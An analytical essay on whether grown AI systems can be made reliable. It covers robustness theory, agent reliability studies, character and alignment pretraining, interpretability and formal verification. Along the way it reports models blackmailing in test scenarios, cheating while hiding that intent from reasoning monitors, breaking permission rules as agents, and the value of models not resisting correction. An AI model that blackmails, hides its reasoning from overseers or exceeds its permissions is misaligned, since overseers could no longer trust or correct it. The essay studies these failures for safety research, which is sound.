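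This fragility has more to do with how Thompson selected circuits than with the fact that they were grown. He tested every candidate on one part of one chip, so nothing penalised a circuit for depending on that part's quirks. In later work, some of it with Paul Layzell, he tested candidates on several chips at very different temperatures and gave them a clock signal they could use. The resulting circuits worked across the range of temperatures and on different chips.

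In 2006, NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites carrying antennas shaped like bent paper clips. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues had evolved the shape in a computer simulation. When the planned orbit changed and their first antenna no longer met the requirements, they changed the scoring criteria and evolved another in about a month.

Nobody had chosen each bend in the wire for a reason, but the engineers could predict how the antenna would behave because physicists have equations for how a wire of any shape radiates. They also built and measured it before launch. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a language model's behavior from its weights.

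### Robust to what?

In 1999 Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed a theory, called highly optimised tolerance, to explain why a system can be robust in some conditions and fragile in others. It applies to systems that engineering or evolution has adapted to withstand common disturbances with limited resources. One of their examples was a forest with firebreaks where sparks usually land. Most fires stay small, but a spark in an unusual place can start a very large one.

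In a simple version of the theory, disturbance *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, and the loss it causes is 1/*r*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the amount of resources that protect against it. With total resources *R*, the problem is to

minimise Σ *p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ, subject to Σ *r*ᵢ = *R*

The solution is to make each *r*ᵢ proportional to √*p*ᵢ. Suppose there are 11 units of resources and two disturbances, one of which is 100 times as common as the other. The best division is 10 units for the common disturbance and 1 for the rare one.

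| Division of resources | Average loss in familiar conditions | Average loss if both disturbances become equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised: 10 and 1 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Even: 5.5 and 5.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The optimised system does better while conditions stay the same, but after they change it loses three times as much as the other system. A disturbance that nobody prepared for may do far more damage.

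This calculation is the same whether an engineer or evolution divides the resources. Thompson's first circuit was fragile because it evolved on only one chip and in a narrow range of temperatures, while the Japan Airlines 747 lacked protection against losing all its hydraulic systems at once. Image networks also seem to face this kind of trade-off, since training them to resist adversarial inputs usually lowers their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

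Carlson and Doyle's models are much simpler than a real aircraft or network, so they can't predict which disturbance will cause trouble. But they suggest that being grown is not what makes a system fragile. Designers usually write down the disturbances they have prepared for, so other people can check the list for gaps. A network is prepared for whatever disturbances its training data happened to contain, and nobody has a full list of those.

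### Accuracy, consistency and predictability

People therefore have to measure how robust a particular grown system is, and its average accuracy can be misleading. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent across roads with different amounts of fog and bends. One system's performance depends only on how winding the road is, so a passenger could look at a map and decide whether to use it. Two others fail in combinations of fog and bends that no simple rule describes.

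Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured properties like these in real AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One of their 12 measures is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If *p* is its success rate on one task, then

consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks scores 1. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success on every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04. In five attempts at one task, this second agent has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once but only an 8 per cent chance of succeeding every time. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but choosing tasks this way wouldn't make the second agent more reliable.

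Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve activities such as browsing the web and handling files. The other simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used the other 26. The agents attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made the tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

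Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. All the models were fairly inconsistent, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most handled failing tools and reformatted data well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. This counts against jdp's view of continuity, in which such a small change should rarely matter.

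Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which attempts had failed. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the mistakes. The study used only two sets of tasks, with one agent program for each, so other agents might show a different pattern.

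Some inconsistent errors are easier to deal with than consistent ones, because people can combine several attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds by dividing a model's error into bias, its tendency to make the same mistake, and variance, its tendency to give different results each time:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

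Suppose a model's code passes a particular test with probability *p*. Its average squared error is 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias² and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so its error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is *p*. A model that fails the test one time in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that fails nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.1. High error-incoherence therefore means that the errors are inconsistent, not that they are frequent.

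The models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain it. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but left the bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't always undo an action, such as deleting a file, and try again.

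Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This offers limited reassurance about the goals that Soares fears, because they measured bias on tasks with clear right answers, where they believed the training objective was not seriously wrong. They worry that when the objective is wrong, bias will become the main source of error as models improve. jdp's model that wrote only "yes" is an example of such consistent failure, since its output had almost no variance.

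The length of a task also helps to predict whether a model will succeed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. In November 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80 per cent chance only on tasks of 27 minutes or less. METR has since revised its tasks and estimates.

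If the chance of failure were the same in every minute of a task, the 80 per cent figure would have been about 93 minutes. The much lower figure suggests that the model failed some short tasks and completed some very long ones, which makes length a poorer guide. METR fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The two estimates imply that *k* is about 0.58. Extending the curve to 99 per cent success gives tasks of about seven seconds. Nobody should take this literally, because a few faulty tasks could distort that end of the curve, but it shows how little a 50 per cent figure reveals about highly reliable use. It also doesn't show whether the model completes half of such tasks every time or all of them half the time.

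These success rates don't measure whether an agent stays within its permissions, and an agent that exceeds them to finish a job may still count as having succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check the airline agents' work for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers kept these results out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a catastrophic failure in one case out of 100.

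## Can an AI be brought up to be trustworthy, as a person is?

People let surgeons operate on them and pilots fly them across oceans while knowing almost nothing about how a surgeon's or pilot's brain works. They rely on the person's upbringing, schooling, years of supervised practice and track record, and on the examiners who granted the licence. If that confidence is reasonable, perhaps people could have the same confidence in an AI that its developers had brought up well. The philosopher Regina Rini (2017), in *Raising good robots*, points out that parents already teach morals to unfamiliar minds, and asks whether their methods would work on robots.

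### What people take for granted about each other

A medical licence is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because it depends on things that patients take for granted. Doctors have the same kind of brain and body as their patients, so no medical school has to teach that pain is unpleasant, and any patient can guess that a surgeon who has been awake for 30 hours will make mistakes. Medical schools have also trained enough students to know how the training usually turns out. An exam tests only a small part of what a doctor does, but examiners know from experience that people who pass can usually do the rest.

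Doctors and pilots also have reasons to be careful after they qualify. A crash that kills the passengers will probably kill the pilot too. A surgeon who harms patients may lose her income and licence, and may go to prison.

Even so, these supports sometimes fail. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot with a valid licence locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Many airlines then adopted a rule that two people must always be in the cockpit, which protects passengers without anyone having to judge a pilot's character.

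Little of this carries over to a language model. It has no human body or brain, although it has learnt from an enormous amount of human writing. It has no salary to lose and can't die in a crash. The company that made it can still be held accountable, since it can lose money and be taken to court. Experience with earlier cases carries over in part, because copies of one model are more alike than any two doctors. But a new model may differ from the last one more than medical students differ from each other.

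Copying also changes the kind of risk. Suppose one doctor in 10,000 is dangerous. A country with 10,000 doctors would then have, on average, one dangerous doctor. If 10,000 copies of a model do those doctors' work, and the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous copies is still one, but only because there is a small chance that all 10,000 are dangerous at once.

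### The detached lever

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the idea of raising an AI in a loving family, using a story from an old television show. The heroes capture an alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids. They take the lever that activates this power back to their own ship, which can then fly through asteroids too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to. Yudkowsky argued that a loving childhood is like this lever, because it helps to produce kind adults by acting on machinery that natural selection built into human children.

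Yudkowsky added that a response takes more machinery if it depends on circumstances. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to detect cold and trigger fur growth. People who watch the fur appear may credit the cold and overlook the genes. They make a similar mistake when they credit upbringing, which varies from child to child, and overlook the machinery that responds to it, which nearly all children share. He concluded that it would be easier to build an AI that is always kind than one that becomes kind if its parents are.

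Part of this argument is out of date, because language models have since picked up many humanlike responses from human text. Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to write any such response into an AI explicitly, but a chatbot will usually answer a grieving user gently even though nobody programmed it to detect grief.

But he was right that the same upbringing can teach different learners different things. In the experiments on reward hacking, a single instruction changed whether a model that learnt to cheat also learnt to sabotage other work. A model trained on stories in which liars get caught might learn to be honest or to avoid getting caught.

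### A teacher inside the brain

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a detailed account of the brain mechanisms that respond to a human upbringing. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he divides the brain into two interacting parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, starts out knowing almost nothing useful and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of evolved, fixed rules and produces the reward signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other partly because their steering subsystems reward different things.

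A scientist may feel ashamed of a mistake she makes in front of a colleague she admires, but evolution can't have supplied a rule about scientists. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors link innate reactions to learned concepts like this one. Each assessor learns to predict a particular steering signal, such as the one for laughing or for fleeing, from activity in the learning subsystem. Inputs that help the prediction keep their connections, and the others weaken. A tickled baby laughs because it detects a slight threat while it is basically safe. As the child grows up, the assessor for laughter learns which more abstract situations have the same mix of threat and safety, and the child begins to laugh at jokes.

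Some evidence supports this division. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as expected if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. In songbirds, some dopamine neurons signal how closely a note matches the song the bird is trying to copy, but these error signals are suppressed when it sings to a mate. Neither finding shows that Thought Assessors exist. The Asterisk essayist, though sympathetic, says the details are far from validated and that testing them might take very large brain-mapping projects.

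If Byrnes is right, a child is trained partly by parents and partly by the child's own brain. Copying only the parents' part would leave an AI developer with what Yudkowsky calls a detached lever, a control without the machinery it operates. However, the theory may have little to do with language models, because their developers supply the training signals from outside. Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to scale to true general intelligence. He thinks researchers will eventually build something more like a brain, and will then have to design its steering subsystem.

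### Does the upbringing matter more than the brain?

Scott Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than what the system is made of. He admits that models trained only to predict text seem rather alien, and that computers are much faster than brains at many tasks and probably learn differently. But he thinks only a fairly small range of minds works well, so capable minds will tend to resemble each other. For example, many accurate image networks form similar detectors for curves.

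Viteri extends this to values. He imagines octopuses that have invented modern AI. They would have needed factories, worldwide trade and cooperation among huge numbers of strangers, so he expects they would have developed reasonably human values along the way. He concedes that a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also cooperate very well. He also worries that an AI could become powerful long before these pressures made it wise, which is why he compares alignment researchers to parents.

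Evidence from repeated training runs partly supports him, since different kinds of network went through the same phases of learning. But models trained the same way didn't fail on the same questions.

Viteri and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, because Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture. According to Byrnes, much of a child's training procedure is innate. The developers of a language model choose both the data and the signals that reward or penalise its answers, so they have to provide what a child gets from evolution as well as what it gets from its parents.

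### What evolution did and didn't teach

Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution did a poor job of shaping what people want. As in Soares's ice cream example, people ended up wanting things other than descendants, and many use contraception. They expect training to go wrong in the same way. An AI's unintended aims could go unnoticed until it became capable enough to act on them in new ways. They fear what Soares calls a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't.

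Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Evolution adjusts genes once a generation, while each brain learns continuously. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. In most species, this learning is lost when the animal dies. Human progress became far faster once people could pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. AI developers don't repeatedly train a system for billions of steps and then delete nearly everything it learned, so he sees no similar speedup available to them.

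Pope makes a related point about values. A modern woman learnt what she cares about in a modern city; she wasn't trained among hunter-gatherers and then moved there. The difference between her and her distant ancestors is therefore a difference between two training runs, and doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change. Learning within a lifetime is a more informative comparison than evolution, though Pope adds in a footnote that this is a very low bar.

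Pope's explanation of why human progress sped up seems convincing to me. But a system can learn the wrong aim without anything like evolution's two levels, as the CoinRun agent did. The comparison with a human childhood isn't reassuring either, since children of kind parents sometimes turn out cruel.

The two sides predict different things. Pope expects that training a model to act in some way in one situation will mainly make it act similarly in similar situations. Good behaviour should then spread if the training is varied enough, and survive as models improve. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the gap between how models behave in familiar and unfamiliar situations should widen as they become more capable. Pope suggests taking one method of training good behaviour and one method of making models more capable, and checking whether the second undoes the first. Bad results would be evidence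 against Pope, but good results with today's models wouldn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect the worst trouble from systems that people can no longer correct.

### A written character

Several developers now try to give their models a character. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document about the model's values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic published it in full on 21 January 2026. It is more than 35,000 tokens long.

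Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* compares the model to an experienced professional, whom people trust to use judgement instead of a checklist. Anthropic accepts that rules would make the model's behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping with a biological weapons attack. But it worries that a model trained to follow rigid rules may also learn unintended lessons. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the user, it might learn more generally to put protecting itself first.

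The company also says that people "can't yet verify" whether an AI's values and abilities are good enough for its judgement to be trusted. It therefore asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other values.

| | Accepts correction | Resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose a little | People may avoid catastrophe, but by luck |
| Bad values | People can prevent disasters | Could be catastrophic |

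This is a sensible argument for wanting a model that accepts correction. But the model also has to learn in training to accept correction, and people can't yet fully verify that either. Anthropic writes that trust in a person or system usually depends on direct checks, a track record or both, and doesn't list a good upbringing. The company acknowledges a resemblance to parenting, but notes that it has far more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial interest in the result.

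### Training a persona

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a method that outsiders can repeat. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and a malicious one. A second model answered a set of prompts in character, and the researchers trained their model to prefer those answers to its own. The trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, which they used to train it further.

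To measure the result without asking a model to describe itself, the researchers told it to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which. Another model judged from its answer which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 answers, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how often each model favoured them. Before training, the rankings of three models had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After the models had the same character training, the average rose to 0.87.

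This supports Viteri, because the same upbringing made different models more alike. The trained characters also withstood adversarial prompts better than characters created only by an instruction. But the method also worked for the malicious character, and a preference for sounding supportive doesn't show what a model will do when something important is at stake.

### Reading about well-behaved machines

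A model's upbringing begins before anyone trains it to be an assistant, when it learns from ordinary text how AI assistants are supposed to behave. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that this early stage might matter because later training can't correct an expectation that makes no difference to the model's answers during that training. A separate team has tested something close to this argument.

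Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. One trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The invented documents matched some of the scenarios but not others.

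| What the model read | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped just as much in scenarios that no document matched, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers. It may still have learnt something shallow, such as choosing the option that sounds nicer, which would be enough to do well on a test with two choices.

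All four models then received the same later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The timing of the documents mattered little. When a tenth as many were added, only in the last 1 per cent of the initial training, the model chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time after the later training, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were included throughout.

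Surprisingly, after the later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure may have made bad behaviour easier for later training to target. The good documents also lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four points and did not protect against emergent misalignment. The team used only one random seed for each model, and didn't use the long reinforcement learning that leading companies now use.

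### Does the character spread and last?

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) describes experiments that come closer to commercial training. They were attempts to stop models from misbehaving in scenarios like the one where an email assistant could resort to blackmail. One method was to train the model on 84 million tokens of similar temptations. Another used 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Both methods produced the same improvement, although the second used far less data and looked much less like the test.

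Training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test reduced blackmail but not misbehaviour on a separate automated assessment. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. In a passage quoted by the blogger skybrian, the company says this training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail when researchers turned off the internal patterns linked to recognising a test.

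Documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, did better. They cut misbehaviour in the scenarios by a factor of 3.4, according to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), although they were unrelated to those scenarios. The company then applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a small Claude model that had different early training. The better-behaved versions still behaved better afterwards on all three of the company's measures.

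That is evidence of persistence, but from an easy case, since the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models harmless. Training that rewards cheating would be a harder test. The results fit Pope's expectation that the effects of varied training spread, and show that narrow training can produce good test scores but little other change. They don't show whether the gap grows with capability, because that would require repeating the experiment on increasingly capable models. The results also come from the company that sells the models.

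### Licences for machines

Even if developers can shape a model's character, someone else has to judge the result before the model does a doctor's work. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that a new agency should license companies to develop AI above a certain level of capability. A bill that David Schweikert introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025 comes closer to licensing a professional. It would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state allows it and the federal drug regulator has authorised the system. Later that year Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in JAMA Internal Medicine that regulators license medical AI much as they license clinicians.

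Some companies already require a form of supervised practice. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to be able to review Claude's recommendations about someone's health or finances. Where Claude controls equipment that could injure people, a qualified person must be able to monitor and stop it.

Critics doubt that exams written for people suit machines. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A person who passes can usually also notice that a client is confused or that a document is missing, but examiners have little experience of which abilities go together in a language model. Narayanan and Kapoor also opposed licensing developers, arguing that it would concentrate AI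 in a few companies, so that one fault could affect many products.

Examiners could test a model far more thoroughly than a person, by giving it hundreds of thousands of cases, but a good result would mean little if the model behaved differently in exams than in practice. Doctors keep their licences as they go on learning, whereas examiners might have to test each new version of a model. Withdrawing a model's licence would also be harder than withdrawing a doctor's, because it could interrupt care in every hospital that uses the model.

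## Can reliability be built into a grown system, or around it?

An examiner who licenses a model has to take it as its developers made it, but engineers can try to grow systems with parts that people can understand, or limit the damage a system can do when it goes wrong.

### Can search produce separate parts?

According to the search-and-design account, search doesn't divide what it builds into separate parts, so its products are tangled. Herbert Simon, an economist, gave a reason to expect otherwise in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, whatever they are assembling falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few steps when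 he is interrupted.

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of interruption, finishing a piece with *n* parts takes on average

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01 steps

Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora has to complete 111 units at about 10.6 steps each, or roughly 1,170 steps in all, so he works about 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.)

Simon thought evolution was in a similar position, because it can build only on forms that survive by themselves. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each unit but weakly between units. Such a system should also evolve faster, because selection can improve one unit, such as an animal's eyes, without damaging another, such as its liver.

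The argument shows that modular systems have an advantage, but not that search will find them. It may also apply less to gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights at once and doesn't have to finish one part before starting another.

Simulations have since shown some conditions in which modules do appear. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits with four inputs. The goal was to detect when the first two inputs differed from each other and the last two also differed. When this goal stayed fixed, evolution found circuits that worked but had no clear modules. The researchers then switched the goal every 20 generations between detecting when both pairs differed and detecting when at least one did. Both goals required the same two comparisons. The circuits evolved a module for each comparison and adapted quickly whenever the goal switched. Switching between unrelated goals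 generally didn't produce modules.

In 2013 Jeff Clune and colleagues evolved modular neural networks without changing the goal. The small networks had to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina". When selection rewarded only performance, none of the networks split into a left part and a right part. When it also favoured fewer connections, 56 per cent did.

Search can therefore produce separate parts if something besides performance favours them. But these networks were tiny, and the experimenters chose problems that divide neatly in two. A separate part may also be hard to understand. For example, biologists are still working out what the liver does, even though it is a distinct organ.

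### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can similarly limit the connections in a language model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

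For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or "dense", models with the same loss. The circuit that closes a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 units and nine connections.

Readable parts can help with reliability by letting researchers predict failures before tests reveal them. Another circuit decided whether a list needed one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and predicted that the model would make mistakes. It did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

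Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, both to train and to run. Barez and colleagues report that such models are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and learn from them what to look for in larger ones. They don't expect to train a leading model this way.

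A small circuit can also be the wrong explanation. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main result and then tested the method for finding circuits. One task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". If the two people are always of opposite sexes, a circuit can get the right answer from the first name or by choosing the opposite sex to the second. The full model was still right 81 per cent of the time when both people were the same sex, so it couldn't have been relying on the second method alone. Yet the search often found a small circuit that failed on those sentences. It even found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself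 is promising.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a different test, which doesn't require choosing a task in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they switched off single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered. They counted a weight as explained only if its rule also worked on new text. By this standard, they explained 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. This is an improvement, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models remained unexplained, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't fully describe what it does.

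Developers can also leave the weights alone and limit how many neurons are active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) focuses on a model in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's perceptron block can respond to a token. A language model described neurons from the text that activated them, then used those descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight while keeping the loss the same required layers only about 2.3 times as wide. But the model has only five layers and was trained only on simple children's stories.

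The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, placed just before the step that chooses the output. The score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see which concepts favoured it. Guide Labs reports that the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used two to 16 times as much computation, and that the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale. However, the labels don't explain how the main network, which comes before this layer, determines which concepts apply.

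An outside test casts doubt on how much control the labels give. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues gave Steerling-8B medical cases and asked it to spot patients in danger. It missed 85 of 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor. The researchers then adjusted the 20 concepts most closely linked to each kind of danger. At the best of the main settings they tried, this corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong, so the model missed more cases than before. Adjusting random concepts worked about as well. The concepts came from a general library, and more specialised ones might work better, but being able to read a label doesn't guarantee that people can use it to correct the model.

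### Using interpretability during training

Developers might also use interpretability to guide the training of an ordinary network. In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, which had produced emergent misalignment in earlier experiments. During training they blocked internal patterns that seemed to represent unwanted concepts. The models still learnt the task, but gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers.

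Making an interpretability tool part of the training objective is risky. If developers penalise a network whenever a scan detects signs of deception, gradient descent will favour any change that lowers the penalty, whether it removes the deception or only hides it from the scan. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw something similar in March 2025 when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote that it intended to.

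Even if developers block a pattern instead of rewarding a network for passing a scan, the network may still learn the unwanted behaviour by another route. Developers can partly guard against this by keeping one detection tool out of training and using it only on finished models. But if they retrain every time a model fails that check, they will gradually select for faults the tool can't detect.

### When a grown system writes a designed one

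One proposal, from the search-and-design account, is to automate design, so that a machine produces an artefact together with a simple and accurate explanation of how it works. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, can now do part of this. In July 2026, for example, agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. The agents' weights are still hard to read, but the code they write consists of functions that programmers can read, test and repair, so a grown system can produce a designed one.

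When a language model writes a program to do a task instead of doing the task itself, people rely on the program rather than the model. If a company uses a language model to answer a million tax questions, the model could make a new kind of mistake on any of them. If the model instead writes a tax program, programmers can examine the code before anyone uses it, and the program will then apply the same rules to every question, even if the model does badly on later tasks.

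But somebody has to examine the program. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work, to read half a million lines. If another model reads the code instead, that person is relying on the model. The agent also writes the comments that explain the code, and these may be simple but inaccurate.

Porting is an unusually favourable case, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and many of its tests can be reused. For new software, someone first has to decide what counts as correct. Some tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, seem to have no readable program, so an agent given one would probably train a neural network instead.

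### Outputs that anyone can check

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding these factors, but anyone can check them by multiplying. The same check works whether the factors came from Cole, a neural network or a guess.

In the example of careful and hurried training routes, a perfect inspection removed the difference between them. Checking an output is often much easier than inspecting a model, because checking requires only finding out whether one answer is right, without predicting what the system would do with another question.

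Mathematical proofs can work in the same way. A proof assistant such as Lean reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. People can study the kernel, the fairly small program that does the checking. If a model writes 999 bad proofs for every good one, the checker can reject the bad ones, so the model's unreliability wastes computing time but doesn't make the accepted proof less certain.

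In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, many of them with Lean proofs. The company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so readers of those results still have to rely on mathematicians' checks or the model's track record.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one people wanted to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that a sorting program works, but the formal statement requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition. The statement should also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input. A formula may also not mean what a mathematician expects. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives. People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, though these are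 usually much shorter than the proof.

Tests of compilers show both the benefit and the limit of formal proof. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that testing C compilers with random programs had exposed more than 325 previously unknown faults. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which comes with a formal proof. They found faults in its unproved parts, but none of the faults in the middle stages of compilation they had found in every other compiler they tested.

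A check therefore makes a system's origin irrelevant only for the property it tests, and only if the check itself is reliable.

### Guarding the part that nobody understands

Most decisions that people want a grown system to make come without a proof. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes "safe AI" from "safe use of AI". Developers pursuing safe AI try to make the learned component itself trustworthy through training and testing, while those pursuing safe use treat it as an untrusted box and surround it with components that can stop it from doing harm.

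A lift shows how a safeguard can be built around a grown system. A trained network could decide which floor the lift should visit next, while a simple lock stops the doors from opening between floors. Engineers can understand the lock completely, and it works whether or not the network chooses well. The lock makes the lift safer but not more reliable, since a lift that never moved would also never open its doors between floors.

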